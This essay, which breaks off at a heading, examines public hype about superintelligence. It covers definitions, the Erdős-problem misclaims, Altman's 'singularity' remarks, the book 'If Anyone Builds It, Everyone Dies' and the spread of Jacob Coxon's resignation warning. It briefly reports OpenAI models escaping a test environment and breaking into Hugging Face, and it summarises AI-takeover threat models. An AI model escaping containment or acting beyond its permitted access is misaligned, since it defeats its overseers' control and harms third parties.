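# Public hype about superintelligence and the responsibilities of scientists who contribute to it

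## Superintelligence claims and the dispute over them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Since 2023, and far more loudly since September 2026, prominent computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have told the public that such a system may arrive within years. They say it could solve problems humans have never solved, and that it could kill everyone. Other scientists of similar standing call these claims science fiction. Most of the public cannot check either side's reasoning and has to rely on people they consider experts.

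### The terms

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence", which he applied to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the word less strictly, for a system that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) gives this definition in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the institute. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, says that the most advanced systems could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. What he predicts falls well short of the institute's definition, because a machine could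 surpass most individuals and still perform worse than every specialist in the specialist's own field. A hasty reader will confuse the two statements.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less advanced than superintelligence and usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions vary, and estimates of how far away it is can change within months. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. By October, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected it in two to three years.

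Existential risk covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It would include a future in which people survived under machines they could never remove from power. An estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe is therefore not necessarily an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then does the same. Whether progress accelerates depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits inside two years. But progress slows down, even with AI doing all the work, if each round is harder than the last and takes longer. Much of the technical disagreement is about which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

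### Three linked claims

The philosopher Dan Williams, who is himself a sceptic, gives a fair statement of what believers in imminent superintelligence hold. As Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lays it out, they make three claims:

1. Within a few years AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI, and this will speed up progress dramatically.
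2. The speed-up will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, where electricity and the internet took decades. Some expect a century of technological progress in ten years.

People who fear extinction must also assume that nobody will be able to control such systems. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

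The three claims are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about 34%. This figure covers only one route to superintelligence, which could also come from slower research led by humans. A machine well short of superintelligence could still do enormous damage.

Williams distinguishes two views within each claim about superintelligence, one about where AI is heading and one about how fast and how far it will go. The best sceptical arguments he knows cast doubt on the speed and scale but not the direction, and he thinks none of them is decisive.

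### From 1965 to 2026

The core idea behind claims about superintelligence dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any human at all intellectual activities would therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

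Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Robert Hart credits the book with lending authority to an idea that many had regarded as science fiction. Also in 2014, Elon Musk said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In 2015 Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill is flooded by engineers building a dam, even though the engineers have nothing against the ants.

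Bostrom wrote in his preface that his argument rested on what was possible and how much was at stake, and did not require a coming breakthrough or any ability to date one. He did not claim that superintelligence was close, but many critics still argued against that claim. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the fear to seeing more efficient combustion engines and concluding that warp drives were around the corner. Hart could fairly answer that this missed Bostrom's point. That answer no longer works for the claims of 2026, because people now claim that superintelligence is near.

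The change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that it had no effect on the industry's pace. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about the danger. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* the same month, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

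The next appeal, launched by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, went further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates, and the institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. One signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition".

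In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public alarm followed in September, when posts by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). By 19 November, a defence news site had published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline claiming that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", whereas Bostrom had given no date.

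### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems are now very capable and improving quickly, but still uneven. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and others have independently verified the proof. Earlier in the year AI produced a computer-checked solution to another Millennium Prize problem and found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Williams collects these results along with measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR tracks the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks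 at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself. This is evidence for the first of the three claims, but it doesn't show a self-sustaining loop. SiliconANGLE reported that, as of September, no laboratory had announced a working version of recursive self-improvement. AI also still struggles with ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, which still leaves it short of that standard on more than half the projects.

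### Boosters, warners and sceptics

Boosters promise great benefits from imminent superintelligence. The computer scientist and inventor Ray Kurzweil has done so since *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he expects people to merge with machines far more intelligent than they are. Pueyo (2018) notes with some disapproval, in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, that Kurzweil also thinks an open free market gives the best chance of AI that serves human interests.

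Some scientists warn of catastrophe because they expect it or think it likely enough to justify a warning. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and make the decisions that humans now make, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had changed his mind, having long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

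Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, or in some cases that the idea makes sense. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, said in an interview that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a different approach is necessary. He has founded a company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic do. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI mostly replays knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That exception is a larger concession than it seems, since AI research consists largely of mathematics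 and software. LeCun can still answer that a machine may excel at both and understand little of the physical world.

Other sceptics have different reasons. The Berkeley statistician and machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. Jordan attributes to Hinton the argument that scientists understand the brain, can copy it in silicon and can pool what the copies learn, and he finds none of these steps credible. He may be right about the brain, but the results in mathematics do not depend on anyone understanding it. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the AI companies, argued in September that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked and that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from a company to its product. Their piece ran in Japan as *主張：「超知能」近づく？*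 (Gebru and Bender, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later has badly weakened their first point but has no bearing on the second.

Some people who expect great things from AI also warn that it could bring disaster, though press coverage often sorts people into one camp that hypes AI and another that fears it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds both views while building the technology. When a social media user asked LeCun whether Amodei was a "doomer", a "hyper" or both, LeCun chose doomer. The only explanations he offered for why a doomer would keep working on AGI were dishonesty, moral corruption or a superiority complex, The Decoder reported. Amodei is not unusual, since Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Kurzweil all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

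A less sinister explanation than LeCun's is that people who both promise and warn about superintelligence are sincere. Pueyo observes that most writers on the subject expect the first superintelligence to be either friendly or hostile, and the result to be either the best or the worst imaginable. Anyone who reasons that way will naturally do both. Jordan suspects a commercial motive, since companies about to sell shares want attention and can use saving humanity as an excuse for missing a financial target. Both explanations can be true of the same person, and neither settles whether that person's claims are right.

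Knowing someone's camp therefore does little to help a listener decide whether to believe them. It is more useful to ask whether the claims go beyond the evidence. Even if they don't, how do scientists contribute to their spread? And what do scientists who speak publicly about superintelligence owe their listeners?

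## What counts as hype

Scholars who study hype agree that it involves saying more than the evidence supports. They disagree about how much support a claim needs and whether the audience matters. Under one definition, every existing prediction about superintelligence is hype, while under another only hopeful predictions can be. In everyday speech, "hype" often just means a promise that failed.

### Rival definitions

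Savannah Thais of Columbia University sets the strictest standard. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) treats any claim about a system's performance, capabilities or nature as AI hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment and are described precisely by the researchers. A researcher who announces that a model understands language because it scored well on a multiple-choice exam is hyping it. Theoretical support means a proof from statistics or mathematics.

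This works well for inflated descriptions of machines that already exist. It requires no knowledge of anyone's motives, so it covers researchers who have fooled themselves as well as people with something to sell. One of Thais's examples is self-driving cars, which Elon Musk described in 2015 as almost a solved problem. He repeatedly had to qualify that claim.

Forecasts about AGI can't be tested by reproducible experiments, because AGI doesn't exist, and no theorem gives the year it would arrive. "AGI will arrive by 2030" is therefore hype under Thais's definition, but so are "there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030" and "AGI is at least fifty years away". Applied consistently, the definition puts a cautious estimate, a wild promise and a flat denial in the same category. Limiting it to existing systems would avoid this problem, but Thais does not do so. She calls the expectation of AGI in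 the near future perhaps the most widespread belief about AI that lacks a scientific basis.

In the looser, everyday sense of the word, a promise is hype if it doesn't come true. Timothy Caulfield, who has written for two decades on the selling of genetics, describes a promised revolution that was renamed each time it failed to arrive, from gene therapy to genes that predict disease to personalised medicine. Caulfield's own definition requires the exaggeration to be "inappropriate", but many people skip that condition and judge by results alone. Suppose a careful forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance. If those odds are right, about three of the events will not happen, and a critic who judges by results will call those three forecasts hype. Someone who claims to be certain about ten coin tosses will get about five right, and the same critic will not count those five as hype, even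 though the certainty was unjustified. Listeners also can't use results to judge a forecast, because they have to decide whether to believe it before the results are known.

In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, Kristen Intemann (2022), a philosopher at Montana State University, bases her account of hype on what the audience needs. She argues that all science goes beyond the evidence in some sense, because generalising and predicting both do. Exaggeration becomes hype only when it is inappropriate, which depends on two value judgments. One is about the purpose of the communication, which may be to inform accurately, be understood, help people predict, arouse interest or build trust. The other is about how much evidence is enough, given how bad a mistake would be. A grant application can reasonably dwell on the promise of a field because its expert readers can check its claims, but the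 same paragraph in a newspaper may mislead thousands of people who lack the expertise to do so.

On Intemann's account, someone can also hype without saying anything false. In 2016 the Washington Post reported on a stem-cell trial under a headline about "stunned" researchers and a stroke patient who could walk. The trial tested only whether the treatment was safe, and six of its eighteen patients suffered serious adverse effects. Its lead author warned against overselling the results, but in the same article described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. Journalists can also hype by leaving things out. Many wrote about athletes' injections of platelet-rich plasma without mentioning that trials had found little benefit for most injuries.

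Intemann counts only optimistic exaggeration as hype and calls the pessimistic kind alarmism. In 1995, for example, news services reported that a class of blood-pressure drugs might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. They left out that the studies covered only short-acting versions at higher than normal doses, and that the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. Other scholars call this kind of exaggeration hype too, and *The hype effect*, an experiment on AI news, uses the word for exaggerated good and bad outcomes alike. Intemann judges hype and alarmism by the same two value judgments, so the choice of label matters little, and a single word is more convenient in a debate where the same person often promises and warns.

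A drawback of Intemann's account is that people with different values can disagree about whether a sentence is hype without either getting a fact wrong. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered that bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, had leached from cages and bottles and damaged the eggs of her mice. Because manufacturers were using the chemical in baby bottles, she warned the public on limited evidence, and industry called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks Hunt's choice was defensible if one accepts that less evidence is needed when the threat to children is grave.

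Applied carelessly to superintelligence, this reasoning could lower the bar for evidence until any speculation cleared it, because extinction is about as grave as a harm can be. High stakes justify speaking early, but not sounding more certain than one is. A scientist needs little evidence to say "This chemical may be harming babies, and we should stop using it until we know," but a lot to say "This chemical is harming babies," however much is at stake.

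A workable definition of hype is a public claim that is stronger than its evidence supports and is made in a way likely to mislead its audience. This combines a weaker form of Thais's demand for evidence with Intemann's concern for the audience. Promises, warnings and denials can all be hype. A forecast that gives honest odds is not hype, whether or not the event happens.

### Lies, errors, forecasts and warnings

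People can hype something without lying. They may believe every word, or be uneasy about what they say and carry on. Theranos, by contrast, made up what its technology could do when it claimed to run many medical tests on one drop of blood, and Intemann classes that as fraud. *Hype in Science Communication* (Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre, 2023) reports on focus groups with 24 quantum physicists, who mainly blamed scientists for the hype in their field. Most of them connected it with the difficulty of getting funding, and one said that researchers typically use money raised through hype to do good science.

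An honest error is a false claim that the speaker had good reason to believe. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated solution to a problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" it was the first that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He acknowledged that he could have searched harder too, but he had told readers that his claim was limited to what he knew.

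Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the people who spread it mean to deceive. It overlaps with hype. A prediction about 2030 can easily be hype, but it is hard to call it misinformation in 2026 because nobody can yet show that it is false. Claims about the present are easier to judge. In January 2025, a rumour spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month (Fortune, 2025).

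Someone making a forecast says what to expect and when, and ideally how likely it is, so that listeners can check it later. In a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026. That forecast was vague, but it came true. In the same post, which Fortune (2025) also covered, he announced that "the takeoff has started", and it is much less clear what would count as evidence against that claim.

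Warnings about unlikely disasters cause the most confusion about what counts as hype. An engineer who says a dam has a one in twenty chance of failing this winter expects it to hold, so she has not exaggerated if it does. She would have exaggerated if she had told people in the valley that it was about to burst.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

Listeners can test a claim for hype with four questions.

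1. **What evidence does the speaker offer?** It may be a proof, an experiment, a trend or an argument, or nothing beyond the speaker's reputation.
2. **How confident is the wording?** "Will", "could" and "one chance in ten" are different claims and need different amounts of evidence.
3. **What will the audience take it to mean?** A technical word may have a narrow meaning for the speaker and a dramatic one for everybody else.
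4. **Would the speaker correct it?** The best guide is what the speaker did the last time people misunderstood.

A claim is hype when its wording, or the meaning listeners are likely to take from it, is stronger than the evidence supports. This does not depend on the speaker's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish, or on how things turned out. A claim that is later corrected was still hype, but the correction is a good reason to trust the speaker next time.

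### The ten Erdős problems

Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, some trivial and some very deep. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI used GPT-5 to go through the open ones. The mathematician Mark Sellke reported that it had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had all been open for decades.

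The problems had already been solved, and GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about. "Open" on his site means only that he is unaware of a solution. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "embarrassing", as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

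Weil's evidence was a label on a website, and he evidently had not asked the site's owner what it meant. He did not hedge, and readers took him to mean that a machine had produced new mathematics, which in October 2025 would have been sensational. The claim was hype, although nothing shows that Weil was lying. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, is a harder case. The Decoder reported that he knew what GPT-5 had done and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". The phrase can mean locating solutions that already exist, but mathematicians don't usually use it that way, and Bubeck is a mathematician by training. About 100,000 people saw his post, according to Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies. Bubeck deleted it the next day and said that people had misunderstood him.

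Oddly, what GPT-5 had actually done in this episode was good news. Searching a scattered literature is slow work, and Bloom said that GPT-5's ability to do it was already impressive enough without being described as something else.

AI has since done what Weil said it had done, and more. In January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's site, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The team counted the two groups separately, and OpenAI needed only to make the same distinction in October.

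In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about the maximum number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that if it is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases. The model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that this amount can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) published the proof together with a paper by outside mathematicians who had checked it. One of them, Bloom, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem.

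The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came with even stronger evidence. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Weil still reported something that had not happened, and readers who believed him were misinformed about what GPT-5 could do. But anyone who concluded from the retraction that language models would never do original mathematics also went beyond the evidence, and was proved wrong in less than three months.

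### "In the singularity"

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. Musk wrote much the same thing on X. Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The word "singularity" has several meanings. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 for the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and begin to improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. For Ray Kurzweil, it is the merger of people and machines, which he expects in about 2045. In June 2025, Sam Altman argued for a "gentle" singularity, in which AI gradually takes over more tasks while daily life still feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*,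 objects that every new capability can count as another sign that the gentle version has arrived. Probably every year since 2022 has brought capabilities that could count as such a sign.

Altman's statement was not true in July if "singularity" is used in Vinge's sense. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that a language model's internal values stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. This is true of a single model but does not refute the claim, because self-improvement would happen from each model to the next. Their better point is that people still started and directed every round of training. By September, no laboratory had yet announced a self-improvement loop that worked without people. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, added that the models were pursuing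 a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) told ABC News readers that, according to Altman, AI had reached a threshold at which it "can improve itself". The article's quotes from Altman do not include that claim, but Zahn's reading was reasonable, since this is what "singularity" means to most people who know the word. Altman said on the podcast that he and his colleagues used to discuss the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way". Saying that it has arrived would do no harm over lunch, because everyone at the table knows roughly what the others mean and can argue. The remark became a headline when the head of OpenAI made it on a podcast in the week after a break-in by the company's models.

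In July Altman had placed the singularity in the present, but in December he said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He also predicted nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports no explanation for the change, although the two claims contradict each other. Altman had quickly corrected the rumour about AGI in January 2025, when other people were the ones exaggerating.

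So the July statement was hype, but the December one is better in at least one respect. Altman said that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it went. He said this despite having a financial interest in sounding sure. AI progress had been extraordinary, and he could have described it in plain words. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Marcus as saying that none of the executives who talk this way has defined the term, which is nearly right. But Marcus also said that no singularity would happen "in this decade", and a flat denial about the next three years needs evidence as much as Altman's announcement does.

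### "Everyone dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's claim has conditions that are missing from the cover. A critical review in Lawfare quotes the full sentence, in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

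Their evidence is an argument that AI systems will develop drives of their own, that those drives will lead to ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligence will have both a motive and the means to kill people. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses this as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". That is too quick, because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence and both sides have to rely on arguments. But an argument with several disputed steps about a machine no one has seen can hardly support the certainty of "will die". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that most people who work on AI safety, including the reviewer, are uncertain and confused. These people take the danger seriously and know the argument well. The blogger at I'd Rather Be Writing enjoyed the book but also found its absolute statements off-putting.

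The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with "if", but many people who see it on a shelf will remember only "everyone dies". Reason's reviewer, who had the whole book to hand, also missed the condition, writing that in the authors' view AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines that will inevitably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that. They want governments to stop the research, which would be pointless if the result were inevitable.

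The authors do well on the fourth question. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he immediately restored the conditions the question had left out.

The title is hype by the definition above, because it expresses near-certainty that the argument cannot support and omits important conditions. Nobody has good reason to doubt that the authors really are that sure, but their sincerity is not evidence. Neither is LeCun's, whose "zero concerns" about extinction express just as much certainty in the other direction. A reader who finds every step of the book's argument compelling will see no gap between the evidence and the wording. Examining the wording can't settle that disagreement, so readers have to judge the argument itself.

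### Is fear a form of hype?

Some critics think all this gives the warners too much credit. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. The critic accepts the booster's picture of a technology that will change everything, but predicts harms instead of benefits, which leaves the audience more impressed by the product. Vinsel was describing technology criticism in general. In a later episode, Vice interviewed him about the idea that AI will kill everyone, and admitted that its own journalists were fond of criti-hype. Thais draws on Vinsel when she observes that critics as well as developers describe AI in magical or superhuman terms.

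Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticize AI hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that doomers and boosters both believe immensely powerful AI is on its way, and differ only on whether it will save humanity or destroy it. They think this belief is false, and that the quarrel over it draws attention away from the harm companies are doing now to workers and to people whom automated systems misjudge.

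Critics are right that boosters and warners share a premise, but that isn't evidence against the premise. In 1945 people who looked forward to cheap atomic power and people who dreaded atomic war both believed, correctly, that a chain reaction releases enormous energy. To show that fear of superintelligence is hype, a critic has to show that the premise lacks support, which means looking at what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. That case was easier to make in 2021, when Vinsel wrote his essay, than it is after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

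The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable is even weaker against people who ask for it to be stopped, such as Yudkowsky and Soares and the signatories of the 2025 call for a prohibition. Someone who only wanted to make a product sound impressive would have little reason to demand that nobody be allowed to build it. This argument does not cover company heads who warn about the technology and keep building it, and whether their warnings are a kind of marketing is a separate question.

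*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that the two men were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's AI companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also note that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but left it out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023 and spoke instead of privacy, disinformation and jobs. That omission would be strange if fear were simply good for business. Their main argument is that what executives want has no bearing on how a superintelligent machine would behave.

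Vinsel's idea is still useful as advice to critics. Someone who repeats a company's claim about its model as a warning should check it as carefully as a sceptic would, because being frightening does not make a claim more reliable. A campaigner who had cited Weil's post in October 2025 as proof that machines were overtaking mathematicians would have spread OpenAI's hype.

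## How claims about superintelligence spread

Most people learn about risks indirectly, from journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, who each decide what to pass on and how strongly to put it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and their colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why people are greatly alarmed by some dangers that specialists consider small and hardly alarmed by some they consider large.

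### The social amplification of risk

The framework follows a message about risk through four stages.

1. Something signals a danger. It may be an accident, a laboratory result or a statement by someone who seems to know.
2. People and institutions relay the signal. Scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends can all change how much people hear about it, how dramatic it sounds and how disputed it seems.
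3. The audience responds. People interpret the message in the light of their values, their memories and their trust in whoever told them, and then worry, act or shrug.
4. The response has secondary effects, such as new laws, lawsuits, higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions. These make news in turn, and the process can start again.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power and brought the industry years of new regulation and expense. Warnings can also weaken as people pass them on. Radon gas seeping into houses causes thousands of lung cancer deaths every year, yet most people seldom hear about it.

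Epidemiologists can estimate the deaths from radon, so they can say that the public worries about it too little. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for superintelligence, so researchers can use the framework to trace how a warning about it spread and what happened as a result, but not to judge whether people are more frightened than they should be.

### Experts instead of accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island alerted the public to the risks of nuclear power. For most of the history of AI there was no comparable accident, and prominent people raised the alarm instead. Two researchers at the University of São Paulo documented this with Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, looking at when users began to associate AI with risk and which risks they had in mind. Existential risk dominated, but it became popular only after the last quarter of 2014, the year of Bostrom's book and of the warnings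 from Musk and Hawking. The researchers concluded that experts taking public positions, not disasters, had driven the perception of AI risk up to the time of their study, though it is debatable whether Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a car maker, count as experts on AI. The researchers also noted that an alarm can have good or neutral secondary effects, such as the new companies and institutes founded in response to this one.

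People who tweeted about AI in those years were not representative of the public, and the data end four years before ChatGPT's release. The researchers left network analysis for later work, so they could not trace a warning from one user to the next or identify which accounts did most to spread it. They infer the influence of experts from what people tweeted about and when.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

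Coxon's thread of 8 September 2026 was also a deliberate statement, and there is enough reporting to trace every stage of its spread. In seven posts on X, Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training new models, wrote that he had left Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He was also optimistic about coordination between companies, though he wrote that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The news stories that followed mostly left out his optimism.

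Part of Coxon's thread is about what people inside the companies believe, which his colleagues could confirm or deny. The rest is about the danger itself, for which he offered little evidence beyond the progress that everyone had already seen. Fortune (2026) complained that he had shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. In an interview the next day, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is much milder than his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly". The thread also contains some hype. Coxon wrote without qualification that AI systems will "soon" be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", though he did use "could" in the line about killing everyone.

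The thread had help from the start. The technology blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, which appeared 18 minutes before his first post. Three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon was more alarming in the Journal story, which the Greek site To Vima republished, than on X. He told the newspaper that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

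Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, replied on X soon afterwards that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade, and that he said Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% did not seem unreasonable.

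Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post that same day. The best-sourced figure is more than 150 million, which The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* attributes to Bloomberg. paddo counted 169 million by the morning of 13 September. Fortune (2026) and other outlets wrote that the posts had reached 100 million *people*, almost certainly misreading the number of views. One person can account for several views, and many viewers will have scrolled past.

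### What changed along the way

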